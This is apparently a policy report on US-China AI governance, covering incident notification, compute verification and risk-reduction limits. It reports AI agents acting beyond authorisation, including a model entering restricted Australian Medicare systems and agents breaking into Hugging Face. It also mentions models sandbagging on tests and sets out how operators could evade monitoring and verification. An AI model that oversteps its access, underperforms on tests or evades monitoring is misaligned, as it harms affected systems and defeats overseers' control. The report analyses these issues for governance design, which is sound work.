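A regime can define incidents by the harm they cause, by how the AI system behaved, or by listing them. Harm is the easiest to prove, and few governments would dispute that they should be told about a foreign model that shut down a hospital, the example Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA. But a definition based on harm excludes near misses. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, has this problem because most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk. An agent that enters a foreign government's system and damages nothing might not qualify as an incident.

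A definition based on behaviour would cover any AI system that acted outside what its operator had authorised. It would catch problems early but would also cover many trivial cases, since agents exceed their instructions in small ways all the time. A list of events, such as the theft of a model's weights, would be the clearest of the three definitions but would go out of date the fastest.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government will report its companies' accidents and perhaps its criminals' attacks, but it won't report an operation by its own intelligence service. If the definition of an incident included such operations, every member would be in violation from the start. The duty to report should therefore cover only accidents and misuse by private actors.

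The best compromise is probably to use a different definition at each level. Companies would report unauthorised behaviour to their own government, which can sort through many reports in private. Governments would then pass on only the cases that matter to another state.

### Telling the home government

A government can only warn others about incidents it knows of. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and neither has a complete one.

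Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin report in a Project Syndicate article that no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Several states have passed such laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to notify a regulator. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways to report incidents, but it has no regulatory powers.

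China's government has far more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin find that it has split responsibility for AI among the cyberspace administration, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies. Some of these agencies lack technical staff, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand to see a company's logs.

Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report significant cybersecurity incidents within an hour. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might know the same morning, while the US government would have to wait for the developer to notice and decide whether to tell anyone. Fast reporting by victims and slow reporting by developers is the most dangerous combination, because the victim's government would be forming a view of the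 attack before the other government had heard of it.

Washington could close the gap with a federal statute, which would bind every developer, but Congress would have to pass it. It could move faster by making incident reports a condition of federal contracts, though only companies that want those contracts would have to comply. Voluntary reporting is the easiest to arrange but the least reliable, because a company that reports an incident risks embarrassment that its competitors can avoid by staying silent. Whatever the legal form, developers and victims should report to the same office. When Hugging Face reported the break-in in July, such an office could have immediately asked every developer running cyber evaluations to check its logs.

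### The threshold for telling another state

Governments need a rule for which incidents to report. If they passed on every report, the receiving desk would soon stop reading them carefully, but if they waited until they were sure an incident was serious, the warning would come too late to prevent a misunderstanding. Under the health regulations, a state answers four questions about an event and must notify if the answer to any two is yes. An AI regime could use the same method. The table applies four possible questions to the Hugging Face intrusion, to an OpenAI model's entry into a restricted part of Australia's Medicare statistics service in June 2026, and to a hypothetical theft of a frontier model's weights.

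| Question | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an AI system act outside what its operator had authorised? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did it reach computers or data in another state? | Perhaps | Yes | Unknown |
| Could that state mistake it for an attack by a government? | Unlikely | Yes | No |
| Could it continue, spread or recur? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both real incidents pass the test. The theft fails, with only one yes, although any government would rank a stolen frontier model among the worst incidents. The health regulations have the same problem with diseases such as smallpox, so they require states to report every case of a few of them. An AI regime could require the same for stolen weights, though Washington would be unlikely to want to alert Beijing if it suspected Chinese spies of the theft. It might agree to warn everyone except a suspect.

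Governments could also misuse their discretion in answering these questions. A government that wanted to stay silent could usually argue that nobody would mistake its accident for an attack. The safest rule is to report doubtful cases too, with a lower-grade alert that requires no action.

### The desks at each end

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up the dialogue in which the two countries are to notify each other of threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Their direct access to their presidents is an advantage, but neither can be on duty around the clock. They also negotiate about trade, so an alert might arrive during a tariff dispute and look like part of it.

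Personal arrangements also tend to end when the people leave. In May 2024 the US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva. A National Security Council director and an acting State Department envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China's technical agencies had only supporting roles. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither the channel nor the envoy's post survived the change of US administration.

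A permanent technical office would last longer, and its staff would understand the messages. Triolo suggests that dedicated staff could work in existing safety institutes or new regulators. The natural American host is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at only $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no equivalent central safety body. The office would also need the authority to alert senior officials at any hour. Sisson argues that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, and the route for that has to be set up in advance.

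Armed forces are likely to want their own channel for warnings. According to China's September text, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI agent disrupted a naval computer system, warnings might go out over both military and civilian channels, and contradictory warnings would be worse than none. Each country's military and civilian offices should therefore check with each other before either sends a message.

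### The deadline, and 84 days in Australia

The starting point of a reporting deadline is easier to get wrong than its length. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice gives two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. All three count from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that seldom checks its logs can report an incident months after it happened and still comply.

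On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were not open to the public. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients. The access was discovered in August, and the warning came on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Of those 84 days, detection took between 44 and 74, depending on when in August the discovery came, and notification took the remaining 10 to 40. One rule could have required developers to review all their agents' outside connections every week, and another could have required them to warn the affected government within 24 hours of discovering an intrusion.

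| Rules in force | Days to detect | Days to notify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 44 to 74 | 10 to 40 | 84 |
| Warning within 24 hours | 44 to 74 | 1 | 45 to 75 |
| Weekly review | 7 at most | 10 to 40 | 47 at most |
| Both | 7 at most | 1 | 8 at most |

The weekly review would have saved more time than the strict deadline unless the discovery came in the first two days of August. Debates about notification are mostly about deadlines, perhaps because legislators can set one without knowing how a data centre works. The calculation assumes that a reviewer would have recognised the intrusion, which is not a safe assumption after the Hugging Face incident. The logs would also have to be stored where the agents couldn't alter them.

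A regime could also require a developer that discovers an incident to search its earlier exercises for similar behaviour. OpenAI had good reason to do this once it had identified its agents on 20 July. Under a two-week deadline, it would have uncovered the Medicare access by 3 August.

Even 24 hours is too long to wait for a warning about an attack in progress. A government could send a first message within an hour containing only what it knows, for instance that a company has lost control of some agents, that the government did not order their actions and that it will send more information later. If it had to establish the cause first, it would lose the hours in which a warning is most useful.

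The Medicare case also shows the limits of a bilateral channel, because Australia is not a member of it. The 1986 convention requires a state to warn every country that may be affected, and an AI regime would need a similar rule. Developers could also warn a foreign victim directly, which is quicker. But Beijing would put little trust in an assurance from OpenAI that its agents had acted by accident unless the US government backed it.

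### Protecting what is shared

Governments and companies have good reasons not to share detailed alerts. An alert can leak, and if it describes an unrepaired software flaw, the recipient learns how to carry out the next attack. It may be used in court as an admission of fault. It also reveals what the AI systems involved can do. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese platform, Beijing would have learned a good deal from a full report about what American agents could do when hundreds of them worked together.

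The simplest protection is to send only what the victim needs: when the intrusion happened, which systems the agents entered, what they changed and how to shut them out. The victim doesn't need the model's weights or training methods. If the agents used a previously unknown flaw, the sender could give the software's maker a head start on a repair, but only a short one, because the victim remains exposed in the meantime.

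The regime needs a legal rule on liability, which could provide that a warning is not an admission of fault and that prompt reporting counts in a company's favour. American aviation has long worked this way, as pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Full immunity would go too far, because a developer could then escape liability for negligence just by sending a warning.

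Members could also promise to use alerts only for defence, but nobody could enforce the promise, and a government cannot take back information once a rival has it. Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. In practice, that will mean leaving most of this information out of the alerts.

### What follows an alert

LaRoche argues that the two countries lack both shared criteria for reporting an incident and a common understanding of how to respond to one. At a minimum, the receiver should acknowledge the alert, and the sender should stop the system, preserve its logs and answer questions by a fixed time. The receiver might also agree to call before it retaliates. This would not require it to give up its right to defend itself, which no government would do.

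The hardest objection is that a state could use the channel to disguise a real attack as an accident, apologizing promptly while its agents kept working. The receiver therefore needs details it can check for itself, such as the addresses the agents used and the exact time they will stop. If the intrusion continues after that time, either the apology was false or the sender has lost control of its agents. Stronger evidence would have to come from verification.

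Officials should practise these procedures before they need them. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety China warns that one side could misread a malfunctioning system as a deliberate attack, and proposes scenario exercises that the two countries could run jointly or in parallel. Parallel exercises would suit the current level of trust because neither side would have to show the other how it makes decisions.

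Some in Washington may suspect that rules like these lead to broader international control. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Notification is one of the easier functions to reconcile with that position, because it leaves each government in charge of its own companies.

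### What safety institutes can share routinely

Emergencies are rare, so desks that communicate only in emergencies will do it badly. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could exchange information more regularly. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a scheme for deciding what the British and American institutes should share with an international network of such institutes. The scheme sorts information into three tiers according to whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

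| Tier | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Incident definitions, standards for testing and for managing risk, testing software, lessons on running an institute | Little harm if it leaks |
| Decide case by case | Capability forecasts, early research, detailed testing methods, test results after a model's release | Useful to partners, but possibly to attackers too |
| Withhold from the network | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights | High risk of theft or of losing companies' trust |

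Testing methods are in the middle tier because a tester must draw a dangerous capability out of a model to measure it, and instructions for doing so would also help someone who wanted to use it. Keeping companies' trust is another reason for secrecy, because an institute that cannot compel developers to cooperate depends on their goodwill. A reporting law passed by Congress would weaken that reason. Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could leave every institute using the same methods, with the same blind spots.

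The scheme puts detailed reports of attacks on AI companies in its most restricted tier. This restriction is mostly compatible with a duty to warn, because Thurnherr allows that institutes might share less detailed reports, and a victim can protect itself without learning how a thief got into the developer's network.

China does not belong to the network, and the scheme is designed for broadly friendly partners. Between the United States and China, the middle tier would shrink. Some of the testing methods that Bessent expects the two countries to exchange would fall in the tier that Thurnherr would handle case by case even among friends. Incident definitions are a better place to begin, because the channel cannot work without them and neither side has to reveal a secret to propose one. Using the facts OpenAI has already published, each government could draft the alert it would have wanted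 to receive on 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face began, and the two could then compare drafts.

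## Verification: checking compliance without exposing secrets

A government warned about a runaway AI agent must decide whether to believe the warning, and a government that has accepted a limit on its own AI must judge whether its rival is keeping to the same limit. Both need evidence from inside the other country, but an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help an enemy.

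### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the usual explanation for why states so rarely limit their weapons, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete. A state could prove its compliance by opening its territory to the other side, and with enough monitoring, neither would have to trust the other. A full explanation must also account for why states refuse this monitoring.

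An arms control deal has to meet two requirements at once. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect a violation (transparency), and it must not give the monitoring side too large a military advantage (security). These can conflict because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state won't sign unless monitoring has at least an 80% chance of catching a violation, while the other considers any monitoring with more than a 50% chance too revealing. Then no level of monitoring is acceptable to both, even if both would prefer the deal to an arms race.

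Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three different cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. They argue Iraq had nothing to hide but expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, because spies could check on them without permission. The Cold War superpowers also mostly limited weapons each could monitor from outside, and agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where the exposure seemed mild.

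States can therefore choose limits that others can observe from a distance, or find inspection methods that reveal less. In the example, a method that let the second state tolerate a t of 0.8 would make the deal possible without changing anyone's motives. Most technical work on AI verification is an attempt to find such a method.

For AI, the severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to examine. If they count chips in a commercial data centre, they learn its layout and power supply, which would help a saboteur, but satellite pictures already show some of that. Model weights are far more sensitive, because an inspector could steal them. Military use is harder still, because inspectors would have to study a weapon's software to check that it obeys a rule, and this could show them how to defeat the weapon. The owner could also install a different version the next day. In *Verification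 for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to be verifiable only to a limited degree even after five years of serious effort.

### From a rule to an inspection plan

Verification starts with a rule about something observable. For example, a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP limits a measurable quantity, whereas nobody can observe whether an AI model is "safe". The United States used the same figure for a temporary reporting duty, but states might prefer to limit something else.

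The designer then looks for something a violator must have. Training a frontier model takes algorithms, data, skilled people, electricity and chips. Most proposals focus on chips because they are the easiest to count and must run for weeks or months.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of compute are what the operator claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether on known chips or in a hidden data centre. These tasks need different evidence, because a power meter in a declared data centre gives no information about a secret one.

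Finally, the designer has to decide how large a violation the system must catch and how quickly. The IAEA has made both decisions for nuclear material. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its timeliness goals reflect how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore don't have to account for every gram, and they check the most dangerous material most often.

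An AI regime could calculate its own significant quantity. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 29,000 chips 100 days. A violator with more chips could finish sooner, so the quantity to watch is about 2.9 million chip-days.

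| Chips in the run | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 |
| 29,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 29 |
| 400,000 | 7 |

Inspectors who came every three months could miss an entire training run on 100,000 chips. The deadline for detecting a violation has to depend on how many chips an operator could combine, and for the largest sites it would be days. No inspectorate could send people that often, so those sites would need continuous recording.

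### The choice of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The table also lists the accounting, re-running and inspections that support these layers.

| Mechanism | What it detects | How a cheat could evade it | What it exposes | Readiness |
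|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from declared sites | Smuggling chips or leaving them out of the first declaration | Who has how much compute, and where | Usable now for new chips, weak for old ones |
| On-chip features | Which software and models a chip runs | Stealing the chip's secret key or tampering with its design | Little, if the feature is secure | Some on sale, but not secure against states |
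| Network taps | Undeclared data moving between chips or leaving a site | Adding a hidden connection | Little, if the tap passes on only fingerprints of the data | Designs |
| Power monitoring | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Disguising the work or corrupting the reference recording | The rough pattern of activity | Tests on single chips |
| Re-running samples | False claims about declared work | Forging records that survive a partial check | Code, data and weights, unless a secure cluster does the work | Needs computers that both sides trust |
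| Inspectors | Missing chips, extra cables, broken seals | Removing evidence before a visit | Site layout and working practices | Usable now |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Coaching staff to lie | Whatever staff let slip | Usable now, effectiveness unknown |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Using a few loyal or frightened people | Unrelated secrets, if the channel is too broad | Usable now, effectiveness unknown |
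| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Ordinary secrecy | Sources and methods of the state that collects it | In use |

### Finding the chips

Chip accounting begins when each country declares its AI chips. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras. Every new chip is registered at the factory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect chip accounting to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. If a factory refused monitoring, members could try to halt its production.

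The register is useful only if the chips stay where it lists them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections and live video tours directed by an auditor as relatively established, though both are fairly invasive. A chip could also prove its approximate location by answering signals from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is nearby. But the chip signs its answers with a secret key, and an operator who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place.

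Existing chips are the weak point. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying their owners. That is almost 39 times the number in the example run, though many may be less powerful than an H100. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. In a separate project limited to large facilities, Epoch found the buildings that house about 15% of the chips.

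Satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. The example run would draw about 29 megawatts, so satellites should reveal it if the operator put all the chips in one place and didn't disguise the building. Smaller sites look much like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips will fail before monitoring of known sites does.

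### Checking what the chips do

Some AI chips already have security features that could support verification. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing shields data even from the machine's operator. Such features might let a chip keep a log that its owner couldn't falsify. But each country would have to trust hardware that its rival might have designed, and a hidden flaw could make the log worthless. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, November 2026) notes that on-chip measurements need tamper-resistant connections and certified monitoring software, neither of which exists yet.

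A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts a separate secure processor next to the AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, or it could control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. An enclosure would protect both, and in some designs it would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues caution that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip. Governments also worry that a processor that can restrict a chip could let a foreign power switch off their country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

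Network monitoring works because chips training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart's simplest version needs no access to the operator's code. Inspectors would allow groups of, say, 128 chips to have fast connections with each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the updates that chips have to share in a large training run. Modest changes to existing equipment would probably be enough, as long as inspectors could check the cables.

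*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits at the edge of a data centre and computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from it. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. Later it picks some at random, and the operator must produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. An optical splitter lets the operator confirm that only hashes are going out. The device also removes ways for an operator to hide messages, such as in the exact timing of data packets. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have published only a design, with no test results. The device is meant to stop the results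 of secret work from leaving a site, and does not directly prevent the work itself.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested power monitoring by clamping a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. When they disguised training in four ways, the software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An additional rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a violator would need more chips or more time.

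A regime cannot assume it has already seen every way of hiding undeclared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that learns only from recordings of the current during permitted work and raises an alarm when the current departs from that pattern. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, so it would start an investigation, as an anomaly does at the IAEA.

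The monitor's weakness is the reference recording. When the recording left out one kind of permitted work, the monitor went off almost constantly whenever that work ran, so inspectors would soon notice the omission. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training and give inspectors no warning. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and then test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work. Kimpson used one small model on one chip, so the results may not hold for a cluster of 29,000 chips.

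Detecting that training took place is easier than measuring how much computation a chip did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied the second problem on an Nvidia A100. They found that a declared operation could cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules of energy, depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. An operator could run its declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume that it was expensive and spend the difference on hidden operations costing as little as 0.51 picojoules. If the declared work took up 42% of the chip's capacity, the difference would pay for hidden work equal to

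0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90

of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about how much power the chip uses when idle adds about 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast.

This bound is a worst case, and the most the researchers hid was 0.41. They could lower the bound to 0.059 if the verifier re-ran the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed, and if the hidden work resembled the AI models they had measured. However, no method of observing the clock is ready to use. Even 0.059 would leave enough room to hide the example run in a data centre of about 490,000 chips, if the result for one chip held for a whole site.

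The most direct way to check declared training is to repeat parts of it. The operator saves copies of its model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. A verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy and checks whether the result matches the next. If the records pass this check, the verifier subtracts the chip-hours the declared work needed from the total the site could have supplied. The remainder is the most that a hidden run could have used. The verifier has to allow some margin for error because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and an operator could try to hide something within that margin.

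The hard part is finding somewhere to do this, because the verifier needs the model itself. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and that reports only whether the work matched. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Both countries would have to vet every component, including the chips.

### Inspectors, witnesses and intelligence

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspection is ready now, but it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The IAEA combines inspection with seals, cameras, satellite images, accounting for declared material, and environmental sampling. AI has a counterpart for each of these except environmental sampling. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can wipe off a wall long afterwards, but a training run leaves no residue once the operator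 has deleted the files, so inspectors would depend on records sealed at the time.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, lets them visit some locations at 24 hours' notice. The host may cover sensitive equipment, provided inspectors can still answer the question they came to settle. A data centre's host might similarly hide screens and labels while inspectors count chips and follow cables. A day's notice would work for counting chips, since few operators could remove thousands of them overnight, but it would be far too long for catching a forbidden program, which an operator can stop in seconds.

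Insiders could report violations that sensors miss. Suppose 100 people know about a violation and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. With only ten people, it falls to 26%. The independence assumption is generous, because a government that frightens one employee probably frightens the others too. Developers that automate more of their research will also have fewer witnesses. Baker and colleagues recommend narrow, non-public channels through which employees can report a violation without revealing the company's other work. Inspectors could also interview employees, which takes little preparation but depends on noticing when someone lies.

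National intelligence doesn't need the agreement of the state under suspicion, so it is the only layer that can work before a regime exists. It is less useful for convincing others. Coe and Vaynman describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which a state that publishes evidence of cheating may lose the ability to detect it next time. If Washington intercepted messages about a secret Chinese cluster, it might have to choose between proving its case and keeping its source. Under a regime, inspectors could follow up tips without naming the origin, as long as they found their own evidence on the ground.

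### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't examine every declared chip, but they can often detect misuse by checking a random sample. If an operator misuses 1% of its chips, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips include no misused ones is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors find at least one misused chip about 95% of the time. In general, k random checks detect misuse of a share p of the chips with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The total number of chips hardly affects this probability, provided it is much larger than the sample.

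However, a violator needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share of a country's stock. The 29,000 chips in the example would be 2.9% of a stock of one million but only 0.29% of a stock of ten million. Inspectors would need about 100 checks for 95% confidence with the smaller stock and more than 1,000 with the larger one.

These figures assume that a check always recognises misuse. If a check succeeded only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of detecting the 1% violation, and inspectors would need about 600 to get back to 95%. The operator also mustn't be able to hide a chip's misuse once inspectors have chosen it, so inspectors should examine sealed records of what the chip did over the past weeks instead of what it is doing when they arrive.

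### What these calculations leave out

Sampling declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones, so a country that hid 29,000 chips before its first declaration could pass every check and still carry out the example run.

Distributed training makes data centres easier to hide. If an operator spread the run across six sites, each would have about 5,000 chips and draw about 5 megawatts, half the level at which satellites can reliably detect a site. Linking distant sites may slow the training, but Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that the slowdown will be small. A regime would then have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones, and many more operators would have to admit inspectors.

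More efficient algorithms undermine the compute limit. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take an eighth as much in three years, or about 3,600 chips for 100 days, and training it would no longer break the rule. The regime could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check restrictions on research itself, and warns that publishing these methods could also help people evade the restrictions.

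Checks on training also do nothing about the misuse of finished models, which needs far fewer chips than training. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring it closely, but this would not work for open-weight models. Requiring every model to pass certain tests would not be fully reliable either, even if inspectors can confirm that they have the right model, because a model might perform below its real ability in a test.

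### Can AI be verified at all?

There are serious reasons to doubt that compliance can be verified. Software is invisible and easy to copy, and the same chips serve civilian and military work. Inspectors would have to show that no forbidden run had taken place anywhere in a large country, and a method that works today might fail after the next advance in algorithms. An official who distrusts China, as David Sacks does, could reasonably ask why the United States should stake its security on laboratory tests of single chips.

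The objection that software is invisible is the easiest to answer, because frontier training still needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The 2026 tests also suggest that different uses of a chip leave different physical traces. The objection about hidden sites is stronger, because the search for chips made before the first declaration would never be complete. A regime could only make it unlikely that enough of them remained hidden to matter. Better algorithms would make that harder every year, and nobody has a good answer to this for small-scale training.

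Supporters of verification also disagree about how soon it could work. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think that many agreements could probably be verified very soon, although most of their methods need years of development. They differ mainly in how much access they expect governments to allow. Harack and colleagues look for methods that work even in data centres used for secret military projects, whereas Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors inside the building can often substitute for missing technology. Both judgements can be right, but the US and Chinese governments have shown little sign of accepting inspectors inside their data centres.

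If states agreed to inspections, they could already count chips, install cameras, seal equipment, interview staff and check that particular clusters stay switched off. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming that it is doing only what its owner declared. States could therefore verify a rule that shut down some clusters years before they could verify a rule about what running clusters may do. Verifying the second kind of rule requires secure monitoring devices, a data centre that both sides trust, and tests on thousands of chips against people who are trying to cheat.

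The register of new chips is the most urgent part, because inspectors may later have to find every chip that leaves a factory unrecorded. If governments began recording new chips in 2027 and signed an agreement in 2030, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before 2027, many of which would by then be worn out or obsolete.

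## Risk reduction: choosing limits and safeguards that states would accept

Inspectors can check compliance only with rules that states have agreed on, and the United States and China have so far agreed on very few. The possible measures range from some that would require almost no sacrifice to others that would stop the development of more capable AI for decades. A state will accept a measure if it values removing the danger more than the interest it gives up, after allowing for the chance that others will cheat.

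The table starts with the measure that constrains a state least and ends with the one that constrains it most.

| Measure | Danger it reduces | Interest it costs | Verification it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Misread warnings | Almost none | None |
| Human control of nuclear and major military decisions | War started by a machine's error | Speed in battle | Access to command systems, which no state would grant |
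| Bans on certain targets or uses | Escalation, harm to civilians | Military and intelligence options | Proof of who carried out an attack |
| Security standards for model weights | Theft by criminals or terrorists | Money, speed and some freedom to publish | Audits of developers |
| Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse | Attacks by private groups | Slower releases, fewer open weights | Tests of released models |
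| Limits on AI that improves AI | Progress too fast to control | The quickest route to a lead | Records of what developers' staff and chips do |
| Caps or halts on training | Loss of control, decisive advantage | The lead, or the chance to catch up | Chip counts and continuous monitoring |

The order varies a little between countries. Security standards for weights would burden China more than the United States, for example, because Chinese developers compete by publishing their models' weights.

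### Words and human control

Governments need a shared vocabulary before they can write any other rule, although it limits nothing by itself. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, has proposed a permanent US-China dialogue to develop common terms and measurements, though he doubts that politics will allow it. He drafted the proposal with GPT-6 Astra. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on what to call the technology. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump thought Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", without adopting the term.

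Presidents Biden and Xi made the firmest commitment so far in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Neither government gave up much, since no leader has an obvious reason to let a machine make that decision.

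The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. War on the Rocks warns that AI tools could steer leaders towards escalation or invent signs of an attack, and reports that a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. A president who launched missiles because of such a report would still have kept the 2024 promise. Each government could close this gap by requiring people to confirm any AI warning with an independent source. This rule would need no inspectors, because checking its own warnings protects a state whatever its rival does.

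The understanding on military decisions reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader but less certain. The evidence for it is what Bessent told CNBC the next day, and The Straits Times quotes him describing it in two ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. If a commander approves an operation and drones then choose their own targets, that violates the first version but not the second.

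VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Both armed forces have reasons to read it narrowly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. An officer with an hour to approve 200 targets chosen by a machine has 18 seconds for each, but on a narrow reading a human is still involved in every decision.

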